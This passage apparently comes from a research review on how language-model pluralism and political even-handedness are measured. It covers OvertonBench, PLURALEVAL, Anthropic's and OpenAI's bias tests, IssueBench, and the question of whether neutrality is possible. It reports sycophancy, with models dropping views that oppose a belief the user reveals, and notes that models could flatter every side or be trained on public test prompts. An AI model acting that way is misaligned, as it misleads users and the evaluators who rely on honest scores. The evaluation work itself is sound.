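The 2024 comparison published with the three definitions of pluralism found that post-trained models matched survey answers less closely than pretrained models did. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that this kind of loss can be misleading, because a single reply may now contain diversity that used to be spread over many replies.

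Lake and colleagues compared the pretrained version of Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended ones, taking five replies to each. On the controversial questions, replies averaged 37 words from the pretrained model and 412 from the chat model. The chat model's replies to the same question were also more alike, with a vocabulary overlap of 0.36, compared with 0.17 for the pretrained model. But the chat model presented both sides much more often, while the pretrained model mostly argued for either yes or no. They then looked for information that the pretrained model gave and the chat model left out. GPT-4 tended to rate replies containing such information as unhelpful.

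Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Spectrum Tuning* that post-training does harm. They measured the option probabilities of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B on seven datasets, before and after their developers' post-training. The post-trained version was further from the target distribution in 20 of the 21 comparisons. On GlobalOpinionQA, for example, Gemma's Jensen-Shannon divergence rose from 0.094 to 0.270. The exception was Llama on a task about random draws from an urn.

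The pretrained models put only about half of their probability on valid answers, which the divergence scores don't show because the researchers rescaled them. In another experiment, each model made 100 attempts at 22 tasks with many correct answers. Given only a description of the task, the pretrained models produced valid answers in under 20% of their attempts. This supports Lake and colleagues' view that some of the variety lost in post-training is useless. But when the models also saw three examples, the pretrained ones produced about twice as many different valid answers as the post-trained ones, so post-training also removed useful variety.

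Sorensen and colleagues also post-trained models in a different way. They showed pretrained models a description followed by many outputs from the same source, such as one person's answers to a series of questions, and trained them to predict each output. Since several outputs could plausibly come next, a model does best by spreading its probability over them in proportion to how likely each one is. These models matched the target distributions better than the pretrained ones in 10 of the 21 comparisons, equally well in 10, and worse in one. They also put over 90% of their probability on valid answers. The narrowing therefore seems to come from the usual post-training methods and data rather than from post-training itself. However, these models were generally worse than ordinary post-trained ones at standard tasks with a single right answer.

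The two sides mostly measure different things. Lake and colleagues studied the information in long replies, and said they had not explored subjective questions related to identity. Sorensen and colleagues' survey tests measured how often a model would choose each short answer, using the method that makes post-trained models look worst. There is good evidence that ordinary post-training narrows a model's choices. The evidence that longer replies make up for this is weaker because it comes from small models from 2023. A reply that argues both yes and no may also still leave out a third position.

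SimBench found more mixed effects from post-training. In 13 pairs of models, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed, but lowered it where they were most divided. Hu and colleagues estimate that post-training directly raised the score by 6.46 points, probably because the models followed instructions better, and lowered it by 1.74 points by making their answers less spread out. However, they used option probabilities for the pretrained models and stated percentages for the post-trained ones. Each method may suit its kind of model, but some of the difference in scores could come from the methods.

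### Comparing free text

People usually want an assistant to write something, and a request for a metaphor or a slogan has no fixed answer options to count. Researchers often compare such texts using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns so that similar texts get similar numbers. The similarity score is 1 for identical texts and near 0 for unrelated ones.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot. They gave 100 of these to 25 models and collected 50 replies to each request from each model. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's replies to the same request was above 0.8. Different models also gave similar replies, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page, and most replies to a request for a metaphor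 about time compared it to a river.

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar replies to the same request should be. Jiang and colleagues reported a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired replies, but they note in a revised version of their paper that this is not a matched baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison, using pairs of replies that answered the same request with different ideas. They found that 20 to 32% of these pairs also had a similarity above 0.8. Much of the similarity may therefore come from answering the same request in a similar style, but this doesn't explain all of it, because pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often.

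Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the metaphor experiment with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. About 80% of the 750 replies used a river, though 132 replies offered several metaphors, the kind of variety within a reply that Lake and colleagues described. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Changing the prompt reliably made replies more varied, so users can recover some diversity themselves. The models clearly repeat themselves on this request, but neither study asked people to write metaphors, and people might choose a river very often too.

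*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) adds the missing human comparison, using two standard tests of creative thinking (the AUT and DAT) and a Harry Potter fan fiction writing task. It places human responses in an embedding space and draws a boundary around them, then measures how many of the model's responses fall inside the boundary and how much of the human range they cover. A second sample of human responses shows how much of that range to expect another group of people to cover.

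The models mostly stayed inside the boundary, but on all three tasks every model covered less of the human range than people did. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, increased coverage but put more responses outside the boundary. Adding more models to a combination increased coverage by less each time, and the combined responses still covered less than the human sample. According to *Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread*, a conference abstract on the same framework, the models mainly missed less typical responses. In the fan fiction, these included writing that was more implicit, irregular or specific to the community.

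This is better evidence of narrowness than similarity between replies, because it compares the model's responses with human ones. But it concerns creative writing, and unusual fan fiction is not the same as a minority opinion. Coverage also doesn't measure how often a model gives each kind of response, so a model could count as covering a common human response after giving it only once.

Researchers can compare frequencies by sorting texts into clusters and treating the clusters like survey options. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) does this for models that simulate a chatbot's users. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to real users, and the ranking of models hardly changed with a different clustering algorithm or number of clusters. But these clusters describe how people behave in conversation. A similar test of opinions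 would need clusters that separate texts by the view they express rather than by style.

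## Counting the viewpoints that a response represents

Overton pluralism depends on which views a response presents, not on how often a model would choose each one, so survey percentages are not enough to test it. Researchers also need a list of the views people hold and a way to decide whether free text represents each one. They have tried several ways of getting both, and a model can look pluralistic on one test and narrow on another.

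### Coverage and validity

**Coverage** is the share of people's views that a response represents. **Validity** is the share of the views in the response that people actually hold. Wu and Bodhwani write them as

Coverage = |M ∩ H| / |H|

Validity = |M ∩ H| / |M|

Here H is the set of views people hold, M is the set of views in the response, M ∩ H is the set of views in both, and bars around a set give the number of views in it.

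Residents in the car-free streets example hold three views. A response that presents two of them and nothing else has a coverage of 0.67 and a validity of 1. A response that lists ten proposals, including all three that residents support, has a coverage of 1 and a validity of 0.3. The second response wins on coverage, although seven of its proposals have no supporters. (These figures are our own.)

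Adding a view to a response can raise its coverage but can't lower it, so a model can improve its coverage score by padding. Validity penalises invented views but not repetition, because a response that states one resident's view in five ways still contains only a view that someone holds. Researchers therefore also need to count paraphrases as a single view.

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, observed padding during training. When they rewarded a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, for matching as many views as possible on a reference list, its responses kept getting longer. The length levelled off when they added a smaller reward for presenting distinct views. The extra length did not improve how well responses matched the list. On questions with five reference views, the padded responses scored 53.9, compared with 54.6 for responses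 trained with both rewards. The added reward discouraged repetition, but neither reward penalised a distinct view that nobody holds.

### How OvertonBench works

In OvertonBench, people say directly whether a response represents them. For *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,208 people in the United States through Prolific, with a representative mix of ages, genders, ethnic groups and political parties. Of the 60 questions, 15 come from Model Slant, a study of how politically biased people think models are, and cover political disputes such as tariffs and gun control. The other 45 come from PRISM and are mostly about personal values, such as whether piracy is theft or whether children should look after their parents in old age.

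Each participant answered three questions. For each question, they wrote their own view in 75 to 300 characters. They then read responses from eight models and rated from 1 to 5 how well each response represented their perspective. Finally, they voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other participants.

An algorithm adapted from Polis, a platform for public consultation, groups people who voted in similar ways, and each group counts as one viewpoint. The algorithm chooses the number of groups for each question, and it found an average of 9.6 for the political questions and 7.1 for the others. People agreed with 85% of the statements from their own group and 49% of those from other groups. Some of this gap was inevitable, because the algorithm formed the groups from the same votes. The 49% agreement across groups suggests that some of them held closely related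 views.

A response covers a view if the average rating from the people who hold that view is at least 4, which means "mostly represented". A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage across all questions. A weighted version counts each view in proportion to the number of people who hold it.

For example, the gun-control question produced six views. Suppose a response represents two of them: the view that stricter laws would reduce violence, held by about 61% of participants, and a mixed position, held by about 5%. Its unweighted coverage is 2/6, or 0.33, and its weighted coverage is about 0.66. OpenAI's o4-mini got these scores. The other seven models' responses covered none of the six views.

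The two versions can differ widely. On climate policy, o4-mini and DeepSeek R1 each covered one view out of four, so both have an unweighted score of 0.25. But about 80% of participants held the view that o4-mini covered, and only 5% held the one that DeepSeek R1 covered.

Some views had only one supporter. By our calculation, each question had about 60 participants, so a view with a weight of 0.017 represents one person. On the question about diversity programmes, one of the four views had this weight, yet the unweighted score counted it as much as a view that most participants held.

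### What the scores show

All eight models date from late 2024 or early 2025. Poole-Dayan and colleagues adjusted the scores for the difficulty of each question:

| Model | All 60 questions | 15 political questions | 45 PRISM questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.219 | 0.492 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.309 | 0.433 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.397 | 0.289 | 0.433 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.268 | 0.442 |
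| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.358 | 0.395 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.226 | 0.445 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.261 | 0.427 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.350 | 0.282 | 0.367 |

The paper gives the models' overall scores as 0.35 to 0.41. Only Gemma differed reliably from the average, so the order of the other seven means little. The models did better than a response that satisfied exactly one group per question, which would score 0.169. Even when the researchers counted a view as covered if any of the eight models covered it, the score was only 0.687.

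The ranking seems to depend more on the choice of questions than on the exact threshold. DeepSeek V3 came last on the political questions and first on the PRISM ones, while o4-mini came first on the political questions and second to last on the PRISM ones. Three-quarters of the questions come from PRISM, so the overall ranking mostly follows the PRISM ranking. An earlier version of the study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, with 100 participants and 30 political questions, had put o4-mini first. Lowering the threshold from 4 to as little as 3.6 changed the order of the full ranking somewhat but left the same three models at the top.

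The models averaged 0.48 on the weighted version. A response that satisfied only the largest group on each question would have scored 0.524, and only DeepSeek V3 beat this. Larger groups tended to give slightly higher ratings, so these scores don't show that the models favoured minorities. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people in a large group disagree about whether a response represents them, which makes it hard for their average to reach 4.

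The threshold also makes coverage of small groups depend partly on luck. Suppose half of the people who hold a view would rate a response 5 and the other half would rate it 2. A large group's average would be about 3.5, so the response would not cover the view. But a group of one would rate it 5 half the time, and the response would then count as covering the view. For this reason, and because people rate the same text differently, even an excellent response might not score 1. The pooled result is better evidence of missing views than any one model's distance from the maximum, but it has the same problem with small groups.

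### Can a model replace the participants?

Recruiting hundreds of people to rate every new model would be slow and expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro as a model judge on the political questions. They gave it a participant's written view and ratings of seven responses, and asked it to predict how that person rated the eighth. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. Averaging the person's seven ratings gave an error of 0.70, so most of the accuracy probably came from the human ratings in the prompt.

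The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between the judge's results and people's. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. To get this figure, the researchers replaced one model's human ratings with the judge's predictions, compared the new ranking with the original, and repeated this for each model. The other seven models always kept their human ratings, so the two rankings were bound to be similar. By our calculation, a judge that placed the remaining model at random would average about 0.84.

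The paper also lists each model's score from people beside its score from the judge. Comparing the two lists directly gives a rank correlation of only 0.26. When we replaced the human score with the judge score for one model at a time, the correlation averaged 0.89, which accounts for the reported figure. Much of the disagreement comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the judge ranked first and people ranked seventh. Without it, the direct correlation is 0.68.

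The judge is too inaccurate to rank models this similar. Its scores differed from people's by 0.046 on average, which is a third of the gap between the best and worst models. The correlation is a less reliable sign of the judge's quality, because it is based on only eight models and even a good judge might misorder models whose human scores were so close. Poole-Dayan and colleagues recommend using the judge to choose a shortlist and then asking people, but a shortlist of two would have included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and left out DeepSeek R1, which people ranked second.

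The researchers also used the judge to score three newer models from 2025 on the political questions. Grok-4 scored 0.348, GPT-5.1 scored 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.188. They concluded that o4-mini, at 0.362, was still the best. However, the older models' scores in this comparison are their human scores plus 0.004, so the paper appears to compare judge scores with human scores. Using the judge's scores for every model puts Grok-4 first, Claude 3.7 Sonnet second and o4-mini fourth, with Gemini 3 Pro still last.

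Fu and colleagues report a score of 0.441 for GPT-5.4, a more recent model, on an adjusted version of OvertonBench. They told the model to give several perspectives and used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, so the result is not comparable with the scores from human raters and doesn't show that models have become more pluralistic since 2025. None of these tests includes the leading assistants of late 2026.

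### Taking the views from online discussions

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) presents PLURALEVAL, a method that doesn't need survey participants. It uses WildSCOPE, a collection of about 1,200 discussions from three Reddit forums, which cover economics, politics, and whether someone behaved badly in a personal dispute. A program splits the comments into single opinions, groups matching opinions, and summarises each group. A model judge then decides which of these views a response contains. The method measures both coverage and validity, but it counts a view as valid only if someone in the discussion expressed it.

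Mundada and colleagues ask a model for a number of possible opinions, such as ten, in one response. This tests whether it can list people's views on request, not whether it mentions them when somebody asks for advice. The judge agreed with human raters on 80% of 100 pairs of responses and views, where guessing would give about 50%. It erred mostly by accepting views that were on the same topic but subtly different, so coverage scores are probably too high. The researchers argue that this affects all models alike, so comparisons between them still hold. That seems optimistic, because a model that writes vaguely could gain more from a lenient judge than one that writes precisely.

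Their most important finding is that models cover fewer views when the user reveals a belief. In particular, the models leave out views that oppose the user's. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. Revealing a belief also affected the models' judgment of what other people think. In one check using the forum about personal disputes, GPT-4.1 chose the more popular of two opinions 77.4% of the time when the prompt was neutral and 71.2% when it included a belief. (These figures measure judgments of popularity, not coverage.)

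*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that coverage cannot capture pluralism in a conversation, because a model's responses may together contain every view while each user gets back the view they already hold. Someone who asks an assistant whether the city should expand car-free streets might read all three positions, whereas a neighbour who first mentions hating traffic might read only the arguments for expansion. A test that uses only neutral questions, as OvertonBench does, would miss this difference.

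### Counting opinions and detecting values

Every coverage score depends on how finely someone divides opinions into separate views. Suppose a response on car-free streets presents two views, a broad expansion and an expansion with exemptions for disabled residents. The same response covers 2/3 of the views if all the exemptions count as one view, but only 2/4 if exemptions for disabled residents and exemptions for deliveries count separately.

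*PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to agree on how many viewpoints a text contains. It starts with 762 opinions on 100 topics from Kialo, a debating website that organises arguments for and against a claim. GPT-4o rewrote each opinion as five longer comments in the style of Reddit. In one task, a model reads several of these comments mixed together and counts the distinct opinions. The best model, QwQ-32B, counted correctly 36.2% of the time and GPT-4o 29.2%. People were right only 44% of the time, and their average error was slightly larger than GPT-4o-mini's.

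The models usually counted too many opinions. On the 47 texts that all 12 models got wrong, 71.5% of their answers were too high, probably because they mistook differences in wording for differences in opinion. A judge that made this mistake would give a higher score to a response that repeated the same opinion in different words. The models did better at matching a rewritten opinion to its original. The best, a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs, scored 85.4%, compared with 90.6% for people. Most mistakes involved two opinions on the same side of a debate. PERSPECTRA tested only models that are now old, and it shows whether they can tell views apart when reading them, but not whether they would include those views in their own responses.

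Researchers used two other tests for Modular Pluralism, a 2024 system that combines a main model with smaller models trained on different communities' writing, and for VITAL, a 2025 health benchmark. In the entailment test, a model checks whether a response implies a value on a prepared list, such as a duty to care for one's parents. In the pairwise test, people or GPT-4 choose the more pluralistic of two responses. A pairwise test shows which response is better but not how many views it leaves out, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out, so the chosen response could still omit most of what people think.

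The entailment test gives an absolute score, but the score depends on the list of values and on how well the model detects each one. Poole-Dayan tried this approach before designing OvertonBench and abandoned it because it failed on long texts and on sentences that make several claims. The list comes from ValuePrism, a collection of values that a language model wrote and people then reviewed. When Fu and colleagues prepared this data for training, only 48% of the samples had no redundant perspectives.

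Fu and colleagues' results show that the choice of test can change which model scores higher. They trained Qwen3-8B on data from ValuePrism, and it beat GPT-5.4 by 47.2 to 39.2 on an entailment test from the same source. On their version of OvertonBench, GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher, at 0.441 to 0.428. The smaller model may have learned both how to represent more of people's views and which values ValuePrism tends to list.

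### Who decides which views are reasonable?

OvertonBench leaves this decision to its participants, PLURALEVAL to Reddit users, PERSPECTRA to Kialo's users and moderators, and the entailment tests to a language model and its human reviewers. One of PLURALEVAL's reviewers noted that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, and Mundada and colleagues agreed to describe their results as specific to Reddit.

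OvertonBench doesn't check whether a view has the suggestive evidence or significant public support that the 2024 definition requires. Any view that its algorithm finds counts as reasonable, even if only one person holds it. The benchmark also measures coverage but not validity, because participants rated only how well a response represented their own view. Adding a fringe claim doesn't lower a response's score, although the response would fail under the 2024 definition.

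This matters most when a question is partly factual. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried to leave out factual questions, but the PRISM set includes "Are there aliens?" and a question about which conspiracy theory is likely to be true. If a model rejects a false theory that several participants believe, its score may fall because it gave an accurate answer. On climate policy, people can reasonably disagree about how fast to cut emissions, but a group might oppose any cuts because its members think the climate isn't warming. A model could describe that position accurately and still get a low rating from the group's members for saying the premise is wrong.

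One remedy would be to count only views held by a minimum share of participants, such as 5%. This would remove views held by only one person, but it could also remove serious objections from small groups. In the streets example, residents who depend on adapted vehicles might make up less than 5% of the city. Weighting has a milder version of the same problem, since a response could leave out these residents' views with almost no effect on its score.

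A reviewer of PLURALEVAL argued that a test based on the Overton window should take popularity into account. Mundada and colleagues replied that research on language models usually treats all reasonable views equally. Scores that weight views by popularity and scores that weight them equally are both useful, but neither determines which views belong on the list. Researchers would have to judge the evidence for each view separately, because a view's popularity doesn't show whether it is true or well supported. Wu and Bodhwani want to know who proposed the views, who judged them, and how the researchers handled disagreement among the judges.

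More participants per question would also help. The 1,208 participants were representative of the United States, but only about 60 answered each question. By our calculation, if 2% of Americans hold a view, a random sample of 60 has a 30% chance of including none of them. If 1% hold it, the chance is 55%. OvertonBench therefore includes some views that only one participant held and misses others that are just as common.

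Views from outside the United States are missing, as are those of Americans who don't speak English. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the scores reflect a particular time and place, and they call for samples from other countries. The gap is easy to overlook because many of the questions sound universal. PRISM's participants around the world wrote 45 of the questions, but only Americans supplied the views that count as answers. If researchers asked people in Delhi or Lagos whether children should look after their parents in old age, they might hear views that no American participant raised, and a model could omit all of those views without losing points.

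## Testing political balance

Political balance is a narrower aim than Overton pluralism. A response can leave out most views on gun control and still favour neither main American party. Researchers disagree about what counts as success. Anthropic checks whether a model helps opposing sides equally well, OpenAI checks each response against its own standard of objectivity, and some academics ask people which party a response seems to favour.

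### Why political questionnaires mislead

Many early studies gave models the Political Compass Test, an online quiz that places people on an economic and a social axis based on whether they agree with 62 statements. Models often declined to pick an answer, so researchers added instructions that forced them to. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger and colleagues showed that models gave substantially different answers without such instructions. The answers also changed with the wording of the instruction and with small changes to the statements, a problem that value surveys share. When the models could write freely, their answers changed again.

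The models in that study are now old, but the objection applies to newer ones too. People are more likely to ask an assistant to explain a tax proposal, or to help with a letter opposing one, than to ask whether it strongly agrees with a statement about taxation. A quiz cannot show whether the model would help the proposal's supporters equally well. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) makes a similar criticism of multiple-choice tests and uses open-ended questions instead.

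### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics in American politics. The two requests in a pair are for the same kind of help from opposing positions, such as a persuasive essay for each party's healthcare policy. Other pairs are for funny stories, opinions, or the research that supports a position.

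As the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads both responses and decides whether the first is better, the second is better, or they are similarly helpful. According to the test's documentation, Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, a pair passes if the judge gives "similarly helpful" a probability of at least 0.5. A model's score is the percentage of pairs that pass. The judge also checks each response for refusals and for acknowledgement of opposing views.

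In Anthropic's November 2025 test of political even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Anthropic considered the top four about equal. The Claude models, Grok and Llama had their usual system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none, so the scores are not fully comparable. Anthropic has found that system prompts can noticeably change a model's even-handedness, so GPT-5's score may not reflect how ChatGPT behaved.

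The percentage doesn't show which side received the better responses. By our calculation, a model that scores 95% fails about 68 pairs. Those failures could be split evenly between left and right, or all favour the same side. A model could also pass by flattering everyone. If it attacked conservatives for one user and liberals for another with equal skill, the judge could reasonably call the two responses similarly helpful.

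Equal treatment can conflict with accuracy too. When a pair of prompts is about the research supporting each of two positions, one position may have much more research behind it. A model that reports this accurately will write a stronger response for that side, and the judge may fail the pair. Anthropic's criteria for explanations include accuracy, but the judge still has to decide whether two accurate responses of unequal strength are "similarly helpful".

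The measure of opposing views has a different problem, because it rewards responses too hedged to be of much use to someone who asked for a persuasive essay. The judge rates each response from 1, a clear and confident argument, to 5, a response so hedged that its position is hard to find. Ratings of 4 and 5 count as acknowledging opposing views, and Anthropic treats a higher percentage of them as better. Opus 4.1 had the highest percentage, at 46%.

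Anthropic also checked whether the results depended on using one of its own models as the judge. On a sample of 250 prompts, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed about even-handedness 92% of the time. Human raters in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. These figures are high partly because most pairs pass. By our calculation, two judges who each passed a random 90% of pairs would agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.55 for GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5.

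The two judges differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one response only said the issue was complex, or in which one side got a better-supported argument. Claude marked such pairs as failing. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on how strict the judge was.

Newer Claude models score close to the maximum. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model from September 2026, gave Mythos 5.1 a score of 98.3% without a system prompt, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5. By our calculation, the number of failed pairs fell from about 69 to 23. The improvement came from requests to write humorous political stories and to persuade the user. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5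 reported that the model was slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article from an automated news site, reports that Anthropic announced even-handedness scores of 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 in October. The site also ran its own test of 36 prompt pairs, with a judge from another company, and Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 passed between 34 and 36 of them. This is weak support for the 99% figure, since by our calculation a model with a true pass rate of 90% could still pass all 36. The larger problem is that several models score 98% or 99% on the even-handedness test, so it can no longer do much to distinguish which is more balanced. Its prompts are also public, so a developer could train a model on them.

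### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI's test has about 500 prompts, with five versions of a question for each of 100 topics, and doesn't compare responses with each other. The wording ranges from emotionally charged liberal, through neutral, to emotionally charged conservative. In the neutral version on immigration, for example, the user asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. In the charged conservative version, the user complains of an invasion and asks why the military isn't at the border.

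GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, scores each response from 0 to 1, where lower is better. It looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's viewpoint with charged language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- favouring one side when the user hasn't asked for a one-sided answer
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason

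A model that flattered liberals and conservatives equally could pass Anthropic's main measure but would do badly on this one, because it would amplify each user's views.

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that the GPT-5 models' bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models. The worst-case scores for the older o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107. All the models did well on neutral and slightly slanted prompts and worse on charged ones. Charged liberal prompts affected them more than charged conservative prompts did. The most common faults were personal opinions, one-sided coverage and charged language.

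These scores have no natural scale, so a reader cannot tell how much bias a score of 0.1 represents. Even the reference responses OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score 0. OpenAI based the criteria on its own Model Spec, and the judge belongs to the same family as the models that scored best. The results show how closely OpenAI's models follow OpenAI's idea of objectivity, as judged by another OpenAI model. The main test also covers only American English and leaves out web search.

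OpenAI also applied the method to real ChatGPT conversations and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. Most of all the responses counted had nothing to do with politics. If one response in a hundred were political (our own assumption), an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 1% of political responses showed signs of bias.

Neither company's prompts include what an assistant remembers about its user. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 ChatGPT users in five American states asked the same election questions in their own accounts just before the November 2026 midterms, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the slant of each answer without knowing whether memory was on.

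With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. The effect is small, less than about 0.1 points on the judges' seven-point scale, and the analysis is preliminary. When asked for voting advice, ChatGPT recommended how to vote in only two of 576 answers. The slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised, which would be hard to notice for a user who sees only one answer.

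### Perceived slant and ordinary writing requests

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) asked more than 10,000 Americans to compare pairs of responses from 24 models to 30 political questions and say which way each response leaned. According to a summary by Stanford Graduate School of Business, users overwhelmingly perceived some of the most popular models as leaning left. A small change to the prompt made many models' responses more neutral, and more users trusted them.

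Human ratings avoid the problem of one model failing to penalize another model's habits. They also measure perceived slant, which developers care about because people may stop using an assistant that seems biased against them. But perceived slant depends partly on the reader. Readers may call a response slanted when it accurately reports evidence that one party dislikes. They may also miss a real slant when the tone is polite and the response omits facts about a subject they know little about.

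IssueBench, published by Röttger and colleagues in 2025, tests what models write when asked for help with ordinary tasks. The researchers took about 3,900 templates, such as a request for a blog post, and 212 political issues from real conversations with chatbots. They combined every template with every issue in neutral, favourable and unfavourable wordings, which gave 2.49 million prompts. A model shows issue bias if its texts consistently take one side. The researchers found that such biases were common and that models tended to share them. On a subset of issues, all the models tested were closer to Democratic voters' opinions than to Republican voters' opinions.

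IssueBench's main advantage over a quiz is its large number of templates. One oddly worded request cannot decide the result, and a model that opposes a policy in one blog post but supports it in the next doesn't count as biased. A consistent stance isn't always a fault, so people still have to judge whether a model should lean the way IssueBench shows it does. Most people, for example, would want a model to take the same side every time on whether a country should allow slavery.

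A Swedish study used a similar approach before the country's 2026 election. According to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), researchers gave Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Mistral, GPT and Grok 77 kinds of writing task on 107 political issues. They sorted the 148,000 resulting texts by whether they supported a proposal, opposed it or were neutral, and compared them with the parties' positions. The models favoured no single party and were usually near the middle of Swedish politics. GPT's texts were mostly neutral, while Grok stood out on migration, crime and gender.

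A model might end up in the middle by writing neutral texts about everything, or by siding with the left on schools and the right on taxes. The middle also differs between countries. A text that supports publicly funded healthcare for everyone would be close to the Democrats in the United States, but most Swedish parties could accept it. The Swedish result therefore doesn't contradict the American findings, even if we ignore the newer models and different issues. Not all outside tests find that models behave alike. *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* (Vivek, 2026) reports on an analysis in which six chatbots handled political questions very differently and some showed clearer partisan slants.

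### Neutral responses and pluralistic ones

Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared how neutral models seemed to people with how many views the models covered, using the seven models and 15 political questions that OvertonBench shares with the study of perceived slant. People saw all seven models as leaning towards the Democrats, to varying degrees. The models that people saw as more neutral tended to cover fewer views, with a correlation of −0.41. Two measures based only on the models' ranks gave weaker correlations of −0.32 and −0.24.

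Seven models are far too few to establish a trade-off between neutrality and coverage. By our calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the observed correlation of −0.41 runs from about −0.89 to 0.50, so the data are compatible with a strong negative relationship, none, or a moderate positive one. If neutrality and coverage were unrelated, seven models would still produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 36% of the time. Researchers would need around 44 models for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of −0.41. *Coordinates of Capability* nevertheless treats the result as proof that pluralism is more than safe, centrist output.

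That conclusion is probably right, but the argument for it doesn't depend on the correlation. A bland reply can be neutral without being pluralistic, and covering every view can make a reply seem slanted. Suppose a model fairly describes all six views that OvertonBench found on gun control, and four of them support some form of stricter law. A reader could easily think the reply leans towards the Democrats, because most of the text describes positions that Democrats hold.

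Paired prompts don't measure coverage either. In the car-free streets example, a tester might ask for one essay in favour of a broad expansion and one in favour of keeping current access. A model could write two excellent essays and never mention the 30% of residents who want an expansion with exemptions.

Neutrality and pluralism are different properties, but they don't have to conflict, because a response can describe many views in even-handed language. An experiment would test for a trade-off better than a comparison of existing models, which differ in many other ways. Researchers could give a model the prompt that made responses seem more neutral in the perceived-slant study and measure whether it then covers fewer views.

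### Is neutrality possible?

Fisher and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper that complete political neutrality is impossible for an AI system. People choose the training data, the training methods and the wording of requests, and each choice can favour some views over others. People also disagree about what neutrality is. Calling a policy "gun control" or "gun safety" suggests an attitude to it, and there may be no third term that both sides accept. Poole-Dayan and colleagues write that this work has "shown" neutrality to be impossible, but its argument is philosophical, not experimental.

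Fisher and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose ways to approximate it. A model can refuse to answer, avoid taking a position, present several reasonable views, or be open about its bias. A society can also have many models with different outlooks, so that no single one dominates.

One reply is that developers can aim for equal treatment without settling what a neutral view would be. Anthropic's paired test takes roughly this approach. It measures whether each side gets similar help, which is easier to judge than whether a single response is neutral. But someone still had to choose the 150 topics and which two positions to treat as opposites. Anthropic accepts that there is no agreed definition of political bias and that other measures might give quite different results.

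The approximations also conflict with each other. Refusing every political request would treat everyone alike, but Anthropic and OpenAI both count unnecessary refusals as a fault. Presenting several views is more useful, although it requires deciding which views are reasonable. "More neutral" therefore has a clear meaning only once a developer says which approximation it is using and where it thinks the centre is.

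### What the US government asks vendors to show

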